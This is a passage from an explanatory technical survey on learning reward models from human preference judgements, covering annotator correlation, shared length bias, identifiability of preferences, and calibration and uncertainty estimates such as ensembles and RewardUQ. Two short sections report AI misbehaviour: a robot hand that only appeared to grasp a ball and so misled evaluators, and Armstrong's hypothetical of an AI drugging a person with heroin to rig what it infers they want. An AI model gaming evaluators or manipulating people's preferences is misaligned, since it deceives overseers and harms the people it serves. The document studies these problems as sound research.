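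Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry model because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Best-of-n sampling picks the same response if we double every reward or change the rewards in any other way that preserves their order. A wrong noise distribution is therefore harmless as long as better responses still get higher scores. They also propose replacing the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether each response was chosen or rejected, without considering the response it was paired with.

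This is a good defence of the logistic curve, but it doesn't cover cases where copies or extra options change the order. The defence is also weaker for reinforcement learning, where the size of the rewards matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for departing from the original language model.

The InstructGPT results support assuming independence more directly. The reward model lost only about three points of accuracy on new annotators, despite being trained on linked pairs from a few dozen people. In a separate test, people who had contributed no training data preferred the resulting language models to GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did. Assuming independence therefore seems to work well enough for predicting which response people will prefer, at least when the new people resemble the old ones. It is much less safe for estimating how certain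 those predictions are, because with an effective sample size of 1,680 instead of 10,000, the true standard error is about 2.4 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

### Modelling, resampling and splitting the data

One remedy is to include annotators' habits in the model. Let $u_j$ be the difference between person j's weights and the average weights w, and let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses in judgement i, chosen minus rejected. The probability of all of person j's judgements is then

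$$\int \prod_{i} \sigma\big((w+u_j)^\top \Delta_i\big)\, p(u_j)\, du_j$$

Judgements by the same person are independent if we know $u_j$, but not if we have to average over its possible values. This is the same hierarchical model as before, with people in place of tasks. To capture a habit like Ann's, the features can include which response appeared first on the screen.

The integral is difficult to compute when each person has many effects. Cattelan explores an approximation called pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of pairs of judgements instead of calculating the joint probability of all of them.

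A developer can also keep the simpler model and correct its uncertainty by resampling annotators. With 100 annotators, the developer draws 100 at random with replacement, keeps all the judgements of each one drawn, refits the model, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on which annotators are in the dataset. In the example with a ρ of 0.05, resampling annotators would give a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for a share near 50%, whereas resampling individual judgements would give only 0.5. Refitting a large network hundreds of times takes too much compute, but a developer can refit only the last layer, or leave the model unchanged and resample the annotators in the test set. The method requires annotator identifiers and more than a few annotators, and it can't detect a bias that all the annotators share.

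All the pairs from one prompt should also be on the same side of the split between training and test data. If a developer instead splits the pairs from four-response rankings at random and keeps a tenth for testing, both responses in about 98% of the test pairs will appear in other pairs in the training data. The test then partly measures how well the model remembers those responses. Ouyang and colleagues went further and removed prompts that shared a long opening, limited each user to 200 prompts, and put each user's prompts entirely in the training, validation or test set. This separated the users who wrote the prompts but not the annotators, so the researchers needed the five-group experiment to test the model on new annotators.

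To test a reward model on new people judging new prompts, a developer has to hold out both people and prompts. If the developer holds out a fifth of each, and everyone has judged a similar mix of prompts, 64% of the judgements are left for training and only 4% for the main test. The other 32% pair a new person with an old prompt or an old person with a new prompt. The developer can use these as two further tests, to see whether the model loses more accuracy on new people or on new prompts.

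## Can more judgements correct errors that the judges share?

Resampling can't reveal a bias that all the annotators share, and collecting more judgements doesn't remove it. Suppose each of n independent judgements has variance σ², and the annotators share a bias b, so that even an unlimited number of judgements would average out at b above the right answer. The expected squared error of the estimate is then

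$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More judgements reduce random error but leave the bias that judges share unchanged. For example, suppose two responses are equally good, so unbiased annotators would choose each half the time. If one is longer, and a shared liking for length leads 57% of annotators to choose it, the bias is 7 percentage points.

| Judgements | Typical error from chance | Typical total error | 95% interval if 57% choose the longer response |
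|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.7 points | 17.1 points | 26% to 88% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 47% to 67% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 54% to 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 56% to 58% |

After about 50 judgements, the bias contributes more to the squared error than chance does. The interval still contains the right answer, 50%, with 100 judgements but not with 1,000, so a larger dataset makes the developer more confident of a wrong answer.

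If annotators prefer longer responses to different degrees, hiring more of them averages out their differences, which increases the effective sample size, but doesn't remove the preference they share. A hierarchical prior doesn't remove it either, because the population mean μ includes the bias. Partial pooling would pull the estimate for an annotator with no preference for length towards that biased mean.

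### How much do people favour longer answers?

People show a small preference for longer responses in both *Chatbot Arena* and PRISM. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate in which a language model, choosing between responses on the principle that longer is better, agreed with people 57.1% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds a "consistent but modest" length bias in human preferences.

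Judgements can favour formatting more than technical jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Expert annotators also respond to presentation. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by at least 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness are merits in a medical answer, so only part of the effect of presentation can be bias.

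### Error or preference?

The same doubt applies to length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detailed answers, which tend to be longer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, also warns that a bias towards style is hard to separate from users' real preferences.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to test whether people like certain features of responses for their own sake. They had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, a feature's correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. People therefore didn't generally like these features for their own sake. The reward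 models had probably learned to reward them because they often accompany better content in ordinary data.

However, removing length from the reward can remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

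A little algebra shows why ordinary comparisons can't settle the question. Let w be the value that people would place on the extra length after careful thought, and b the additional pull that they would regard as a mistake. If the two responses are otherwise equal,

$$P(\text{choose the longer response}) = \sigma(w + b)$$

A share of 57% implies that w + b = 0.28. People might value length at 0.28 and make no mistake, or value it at 0 and make a mistake of 0.28. They might also dislike it, with w = −0.3 and b = 0.58. All three explanations fit any number of such comparisons equally well.

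A prior does not remove this ambiguity. Suppose w and b have independent normal priors with mean zero and standard deviations $\tau_w$ and $\tau_b$. With unlimited judgements, the estimate of w is $0.28\,\tau_w^2/(\tau_w^2+\tau_b^2)$. The table uses $\tau_w = 0.5$.

| Assumed $\tau_b$ | Estimated value of length | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
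| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The usual Bradley–Terry fit corresponds to the row where $\tau_b$ is 0. It attributes the whole effect to what people value, and the judgements contain no evidence for or against doing so.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is of little use on its own, because almost all the difficulty lies in deciding how to update it. Updating requires a *bridging law*, an assumption that links what people do to what they want.

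One common bridging law is that people know their own reward functions and choose according to them with random noise. The Bradley–Terry model is an example. Armstrong considers this law false because people have an imperfect idea of what they want and make systematic errors. A law that only acknowledged these errors would be true but too vague to use. An AI system would need a joint prior over people's rewards and how they act on them, as in the example with w and b.

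His argument rests on a theorem from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper describes a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. A planner that produces π whatever the reward function is will fit when paired with any R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

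Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices is not enough to identify what they want. An explanation here pairs what the person wants with how they choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Among the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and chooses by fixed habit, that they want exactly what they choose, and that they want the opposite and always choose wrongly. Each requires little more than a description of the choices.

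A realistic explanation must also include when people make mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For instance, it must explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. We can't even distinguish a realistic reward function from its exact opposite by choosing the simpler explanation, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely any longer.

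The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The proofs about simple explanations also assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. But more data can't fix the inference, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete knowledge of how the person would behave in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

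Developers already use assumptions like these. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the padded, vague or otherwise exaggerated response was labelled as the worse one. The models' disagreement with the human majority on controlled pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's choice whenever the same clinician had rated the rejected answer higher for accuracy or harmlessness, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. This assumes that those ratings are more trustworthy than overall choices. But if most clinicians share a mistaken belief about a drug, both their ratings and their choices will reflect it.

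### Shah's reply

Armstrong also argued that an AI system with the wrong bridging law might drug a person with heroin, because the person would then ask for more and the system would count this as satisfying their preferences. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah responds to this claim in the discussion under Armstrong's post.

Shah agrees that this could happen if one part of the system acts while a separate part infers preferences by a fixed rule. The acting part could then earn more reward by steering the inference towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. In an *assistance game*, a single system infers the person's reward function, which is fixed from the start, and acts on it. Shah argues that the best strategy in such a game would not steer the inference in this way.

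A consistent Bayesian can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction. Suppose the system thinks there is a 50% chance that someone wants heroin. An honest question might raise this to 90% or lower it to 10%, with equal probability, so the average remains 50%. If the system knows that a drugged person will say yes whatever they originally wanted, their yes is not evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

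Armstrong answers that the behaviour would not count as rigging by the system's own criteria. If its bridging law makes a request for heroin proof of a preference for it, supplying the drug is just an efficient way to satisfy that preference. Shah replies that a system with a fixed reward function cannot treat the person as not wanting heroin and then wanting it within the same episode.

Shah's reply addresses the incentive to manipulate what the system learns, but not the need for a correct bridging law. He accepts that a system with a false model of people could learn the wrong preferences and act on them. For past judgements, only this second problem matters, because a new system can no longer influence them. A perfectly consistent Bayesian that assumes a $\tau_b$ of 0 will still conclude from the example that people value length at 0.28.

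### What different tasks add

Some ambiguities do disappear when a system observes the same person in several tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a person's reward into two parts:

$$Y_t = \theta_* + R_t$$

The first part, $\theta_*$, contains general concerns such as safety and courtesy and is the same in every task. The second, $R_t$, is the goal of task $t$, which the system knows. For a self-driving car, $R_t$ might reward successful parking, while $\theta_*$ includes the driver's unwillingness to block in another car.

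Suppose blocking someone in has an unknown value θ between −1 and 1, and not parking is worth 0. The driver takes the space if θ + R is positive. If the driver refuses when R is 0, θ must be negative, but it could be any negative value in the range. If the driver accepts when R is 0.5, θ is above −0.5. If the driver then refuses when R is 0.25, θ is between −0.5 and −0.25. Each well-chosen task halves the range, so seven tasks narrow it to a width of less than 0.02.

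Amin and colleagues prove that if a system can choose its tasks, it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to find every component of $\theta_*$ to within ε. A single task can test all the components at once, so the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the number of components. Like comparisons, demonstrations cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, but such a constant does not affect behaviour.

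#### A limit on mistakes

A system usually has to handle whatever tasks come up. In that setting, it proposes how to act in each task. A proposal that is worse than the best one by more than ε counts as a mistake, and the person intervenes only after a mistake, by demonstrating the best behaviour.

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains all the values of $\theta_*$ still considered possible. It acts as if the centre were correct. After a mistake, the demonstration shows on which side of a plane through the centre the true value lies, so the algorithm discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. Each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a factor of $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, or about 4% with ten dimensions. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

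$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

With ten dimensions and an ε of 0.1, this is about 1,065 mistakes, no matter how many tasks follow. In the worst case, any algorithm must provably make on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes.

A system can make few mistakes without having learned the reward function. If it faces the same task every day, it can copy the first demonstration perfectly and learn nothing more about $\theta_*$. To identify $\theta_*$, the available actions must differ in every feature that affects the reward. For example, the system could not learn the value of length from a million comparisons between answers of equal length.

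#### The same error in every task

The proofs assume that the person's demonstrations are optimal. Suppose instead that the person acts on $\theta_* + b + R_t$, with the same error b in every task. The mathematics stays the same with $\theta_* + b$ in place of $\theta_*$, so the algorithm learns $\theta_* + b$ without separating the person's values from the error.

In the parking example, suppose the driver's considered value of θ is −0.4, but the driver consistently underestimates the inconvenience to others and acts as if θ were −0.1. The halving procedure then converges on −0.1. The demonstrations never contradict one another, so they don't reveal the error. The driver doesn't complain about the car's behaviour either, because they judge it with the same mistaken estimate. The limit on mistakes still holds, but it now applies only to mistakes the driver recognises.

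Variety can reveal an error if the error varies in a known way. Suppose 57% of hurried annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses, compared with 52% of annotators who have plenty of time. If we assume that the unhurried annotators have no bias and that both groups value length equally, w is 0.08 and b is 0.20 for the hurried group. The Skywork team relied on a similar assumption when its gold standard was judgements from people who had searched for facts and run code.

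### Estimating how well people judge

Another approach is to model the judges along with the reward function. Every method that does this needs information that the judgements don't contain.

#### Attentive and careless users

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study the choices that ordinary chatbot users make when a service shows them two responses. Some users read both carefully, while others click at random. The researchers propose generating the two responses with different language models, A and B. If μ is the share of comparisons that A wins among careful judges, the probability that user j chooses A is

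$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 70%, a user who chooses A 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and the developer then keeps only the judgements of the more attentive ones.

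The choices alone can't determine both a user's attentiveness and μ. A user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 60%, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with a μ of 100%. Cai and Li therefore use a separate estimate of μ, which they suggest engineers or language experts could make from a few tens of labelled examples. Such an estimate would be rough. With 50 examples, a true μ of 70% could easily be estimated as 64% or 76%, which would put the same user's attentiveness at about 0.7 or 0.4.

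The method corrects for random clicking but not for biases that the judges share. If A writes longer answers, and both the experts and most users prefer longer answers, users who don't favour length will appear careless and the filter will remove their judgements first. It may also remove the judgements of a group of attentive users who disagree with the majority.

#### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a separate number β for each annotator. An annotator with a high β nearly always chooses the response with the higher reward, and one with a β of 0 chooses at random. Before each query, the algorithm calculates which annotator's answer would, on average, make its estimate of the reward function most accurate, and sends the query to that annotator.

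The best annotator to ask is often one who makes more mistakes. An annotator with a β of 10 chooses the better response 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5 and almost 100% of the time when it is 1, so their choices hardly show how large the gap is. With a β of 1, the figures are 62% and 73%, so the two gaps can be told apart with enough answers.

The outside information is each annotator's β, which Barnett and colleagues assume is known in advance. Comparisons can't determine β unless the scale of rewards is fixed, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities the same. In this model, mistakes can only move those probabilities towards 50%. No positive β makes an annotator choose the worse response more often than the better one, so a shared liking for longer responses becomes part of the estimated reward.

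#### What the evaluator believes

Some shared errors come from false beliefs about what an AI system did. In an early OpenAI experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball, so people gave it positive feedback. More people watching the same video would have made the same mistake.

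Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe behaviour by a list of features, each with a value $R_\omega$ to the evaluator. Let $\lambda_\omega$ be how strongly feature ω was really present and $\epsilon_\omega$ how strongly the evaluator believed it was present. Then

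$$\text{true value} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

Suppose the features are "hand near the ball" and "ball grasped". The evaluator watches the misleading video, believes that both are present, and gives a score of 1. The two values must then add up to 1, but the score doesn't show how much each contributes. A second video, filmed from the side, clearly shows the hand near the ball without touching it, and the evaluator gives it 0. Being near the ball is therefore worth 0 and grasping it is worth 1. The developer can then correct the first video's score from 1 to 0.

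Lang and Forré prove that the true values are fully determined if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur. Varied tasks can therefore correct a shared error when the developer knows what the evaluator believed in each one.

The outside information consists of that knowledge and the list of features that matter to the evaluator. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify either exactly, but they show that a developer can use a different list if a linear translation connects it to the evaluator's own features and beliefs. They suggest building such a list from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical and tests the idea only on small constructed examples.

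Modelling annotators' beliefs could correct part of their preference for long answers. If they choose a long answer because they wrongly believe it is more accurate, a belief model would attribute the choice to accuracy instead of length. If they know it is no more accurate and prefer it anyway, there is no false belief to correct, and someone still has to decide whether that preference should count.

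## How is a reward model's uncertainty measured, and how well calibrated is it?

When a well-calibrated reward model predicts an 80% preference for one response, people choose that response about 80% of the time. Because calibration is measured against people's choices, a well-calibrated model can still reproduce its annotators' mistakes. If 57% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers, the calibrated prediction is 57%.

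### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins, find the difference between the average prediction $\bar p_m$ and the observed share $\bar y_m$ in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons $n_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\big|$$

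The table shows an invented test with 1,000 comparisons. Each prediction is the probability of the response that the model favours.

| Predicted probability | Comparisons | Average prediction | Favoured response chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 500 | 55% | 54% | 1 point |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| 80–100% | 200 | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.7 points. The model is overconfident, and its most confident predictions have a larger calibration error than this average.

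A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that a model is useful. A model that predicts 50% for every comparison has an ECE of zero if we enter each comparison twice, once in each order, because the first response then wins in exactly half of the entries.

Small bins cause the opposite problem and overstate the calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 70% for 25 comparisons, the observed share will differ from 70% by about 7 points on average, by chance. With 1,000 comparisons, the average difference is about 1 point. The formula takes absolute values, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

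### Errors that cancel between tasks

Suppose a reward model predicts a 70% preference in 1,000 comparisons of programs and in 1,000 comparisons of condolence letters.

| Comparisons | Prediction | Favoured response chosen | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Letters | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Both together | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The pooled test gives a perfect result, although the model is off by 20 percentage points on every comparison. The reward gap is 0.85 in both tasks, but it should be 2.2 for programs and 0 for letters. A system trained on these scores would learn too little from the programs and would adopt a style of letter that people like no better than the alternative.

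Complete pooling tends to produce this pattern. When the loss is at its minimum, its slope with respect to every weight in the final layer is zero, which means that

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\Delta_i = 0$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to recorded choice i and $\Delta_i$ is the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses. Underestimates and overestimates along each feature therefore balance over the pooled training data. Nothing makes them balance within each task. The same cancellation can happen between annotators, which is why Raj fitted a separate, shrunken line for each person.

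Testing each task separately leaves fewer comparisons per test, so bins become unreliable. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a bound that needs no bins. The true calibration error on a task is at least the difference between the average prediction and the overall share of choices that match. For the letters, that difference is 20 points, and 100 comparisons would be enough to detect it, since the standard error is about 5 points. A difference of zero doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, because errors can also cancel within a task.

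Developers should also test calibration on tasks left out of training. A model can be well calibrated on every task in its training data because that data reflects how often people agree on those tasks, but it contains no such information about a new task.

Even good calibration within a task may not help with best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to a single prompt. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes methods whose confidence matches their average accuracy but often fails to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A method could match its average accuracy by learning which questions are hard and giving all the answers to a question similar confidence.

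### What a single label leaves out

A training triple (a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response) looks the same whether 51% or 99% of people would prefer the chosen response. Ten judgements of the same pair would usually distinguish the two cases. All ten would favour the chosen response about 90% of the time if the true share were 99%, but only about 0.1% of the time if it were 51%. Most datasets have only one recorded label per pair, so a reward model has to learn the difference from many similar pairs.

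It can do so only if training uses a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to a prediction that equals the true probability. Let q be the true share of people who prefer a response and p the prediction. The expected logarithmic loss and the expected Brier score (the squared error) are

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

A scoring rule is proper if its expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability p equals the true probability q. The expected absolute error, $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$, is a straight line in p, so for any q above one half it is lowest at p = 1. A model trained to minimise it would predict 100% when the true probability is 51%. Accuracy is the same whether the model predicts 51% or 99%. The standard Bradley–Terry loss is the logarithmic loss, which is proper.

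Proper scores also penalize errors that cancel out in a pooled ECE. In the example with programs and letters, predicting 70% everywhere gives a Brier score of 0.21, while predicting 90% and 50% would give 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. But a developer who sees only the 0.21 can't tell that anything is wrong, because a perfectly calibrated model would get the same score if every pair split 70 to 30. The score becomes informative when compared with another model's score on the same data. Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score and logarithmic loss as their main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

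A graded label gives the share of people who preferred each response. If seven of ten people chose response 1, the developer can substitute 0.7 for q in the logarithmic loss, and the loss for that pair is lowest when the model predicts 70%. The model can then learn that people disagree about this pair without training on many similar ones.

A reward model trained only on majority votes is less well calibrated to individual choices than one trained on a single person's choice for each comparison. If 60% of people prefer a response, it wins a vote among five randomly chosen people 68% of the time, and if 80% prefer it, it wins 94% of the time. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to predict 68% and 94%, which are correct for a majority vote but too high for one person's choice.

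Ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better" describe how strongly one person feels, not how many people agree. For example, everyone may prefer the same response, but only slightly. To use such ratings as probabilities, a developer has to assume a way to convert them and then check it against repeated judgements.

### Where uncertainty estimates come from

A predicted probability combines both kinds of uncertainty. If we have a distribution over plausible reward models θ, each predicting a probability $p_\theta$ for the same comparison, the variance of the next judgement splits into two parts:

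$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Suppose two equally plausible models predict 90% and 10%. The average is 50%, and the total variance of 0.25 consists of 0.16 epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. If both models predict 50%, the total is again 0.25, but all of it is aleatoric. More judgements would greatly reduce the uncertainty in the first case but hardly at all in the second. ECE is based only on the average prediction, so it can't show whether a method divides the uncertainty correctly.

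#### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several reward models that start from different random weights or train on different samples of the judgements. Their disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty, since models that fit the same data should differ most where the data provide little information. Training many full language models takes a lot of compute, so developers often train several small networks, called heads, on the features of one frozen language model. Others train several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights spread through the language model. *Monte Carlo dropout* instead uses a single network, switching off random parts of it at prediction time and measuring how much the results vary.

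All of these measure only the differences between the copies, so they miss any bias that the copies share.

#### A Laplace approximation on the last layer

The second approach calculates the uncertainty from the data. It starts from the set-up described earlier, a frozen language model with a normal prior of variance 1/λ on each weight of the final layer. The Laplace approximation then gives the weights a normal posterior with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

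$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{reward gap}) = \Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta$$

and Δ is the difference in features between the two new responses. Each past judgement adds precision along the features in which its two responses differed.

In a simple example, the model has two features, length and tone, and λ = 1. The data contain 20 comparisons in which the responses differed by one unit of length but had the same tone, and people were almost evenly split. H is then 1 + 20 × 0.25 = 6 for length and 1 for tone. The reward gap has a standard deviation of 0.41 for a new pair that differs only by one unit of length, and 1 for a pair that differs only by one unit of tone, which is the same as before any judgements.

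This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as relevant judgements accumulate. However, it covers only uncertainty about the final layer's weights, not possible flaws in the features. If the language model gives a legal argument and a plausible imitation of one the same features, the calculated reward gap between them is zero, with a standard deviation of zero.

#### Models that output a mean and a variance

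A *mean–variance* model has a second output, so each response gets a normal distribution of rewards with mean μ and variance s². The preference probability follows the same approximation as in VRF, with the variances of the two responses added together:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{1+\pi(s_1^2+s_2^2)/8}}\right)$$

The variance captures aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement between annotators, and doesn't have to shrink as data accumulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar distributional method to find mixed instructions.

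Comparisons determine this variance only weakly. A gap of 2 with a total variance of 7.6 gives a 73% preference, and so does a gap of 1 with no variance. Telling these cases apart requires assuming that similar responses have similar means and variances. On unfamiliar text, the variance is extrapolated, so it can be wrong in the same way as the reward.

### How well disagreement tracks error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether an ensemble's disagreement shows where its predictions are wrong. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained the whole copy on comparisons between summaries. They also varied the data by giving each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2 when training each copy.

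The average predictions were well calibrated overall, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. But when the researchers used the ensemble's disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for training, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

To find out why, they needed the true probability for every pair, so they trained one model on all the human judgements, treated its predictions as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of this artificial data and compared each ensemble's disagreement on a pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three copies of the model and highest, at 0.36, with 42 copies. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation.

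Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models, and speculate that ensembles of thousands of copies might also be good enough. They tested only summaries and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so a different task or a larger model could give a different correlation.

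#### RewardUQ

A larger comparison came out in February 2026. *RewardUQ* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, tests four methods in the same framework.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on a frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 adapters with a final layer each | 4 billion |
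| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 random masks in a model trained with direct preference optimisation | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on the final layer | 32 billion |

The researchers started either from ordinary Qwen3 language models or from the Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. They chose settings on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 pairs, and also trained on a Skywork dataset of 77,000 pairs and the 273,000 pairs behind the Tulu 3 language model. They tested the models on RewardBench and calculated the metrics within each of its four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) before averaging. This stops errors from cancelling between categories, though they can still cancel within one.

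Each method produces a reward r and an uncertainty u, which give the interval r ± βu, where β sets the width. If the interval is 1.5 to 2.5 for one response and 0.7 to 1.3 for another, the gap is between 0.2 and 1.8, so the preference probability is between 55% and 86%. The *expected bound calibration error* measures how far the observed shares fall outside such bounds. If the average upper bound in a bin is 86% and the observed share is 90%, the bin contributes 4 points. If the share is 80%, it contributes nothing. Bounds of 0% and 100% would always give an error of zero, so a low error is meaningful only if the intervals are reasonably narrow.

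To reward narrow intervals, the researchers count a prediction as confident when the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}$$

The table applies it to three invented models that are each right on 800 of 1,000 comparisons.

| Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate when confident | Ranking score |
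|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 40 | 7.7% | 0.46 |
| 640 | 80 | 11.1% | 0.54 |
| 800 | 200 | 20.0% | 0.40 |

The score penalises a model that is confident about everything. However, it ranks the second model above the first, even though the second makes more errors when it is confident. A developer who needs to avoid confident errors might choose the first. The researchers acknowledge such trade-offs in the score.

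The size of the language model and its starting point mattered most. Starting from Skywork-Reward-V2 particularly helped the ensemble of heads and the Bayesian head, because they can't change the features they receive. The other two methods adjust the language model itself, so they depend less on its starting point. They beat the ensemble of heads and the Bayesian head when all four started from ordinary Qwen3 models. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback.

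Larger models brought diminishing returns in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 10 points and the bound error below 4, but the bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model.

The bounds are less informative than they look because each response gets its own interval. In the example with length and tone, suppose one response is a unit longer and both have one unit of tone. The unknown weight on tone affects both scores equally, so it cancels in the gap between them, which has a standard deviation of 0.41. The separate scores have standard deviations of 1.08 and 1, and combining their intervals gives a range for the gap that is about five times too wide. To save computation, the researchers also leave out the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, which narrows the intervals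 by counting each judgement as at least four times as informative as it is. They use a β of 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the ensemble of heads and dropout. The width of the intervals depends on these choices as well as on the data.

*RewardUQ* does not overturn the older result from Gleave and Irving, who measured whether uncertainty rises and falls with the error on each pair. *RewardUQ* measures how often confident predictions are right, and a better starting model can improve that by making more predictions correct. The 20 heads still share one set of features, so their disagreement can't reveal mistakes in those features.

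### Two probabilistic designs

Some researchers build the distribution into the reward model itself. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. It takes these from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the digits, so it needs no extra layer. The probability that people prefer the chosen response is the probability that its rating is higher:

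$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sum_{s=2}^{9} p(s \mid y^+)\sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t \mid y^-)$$

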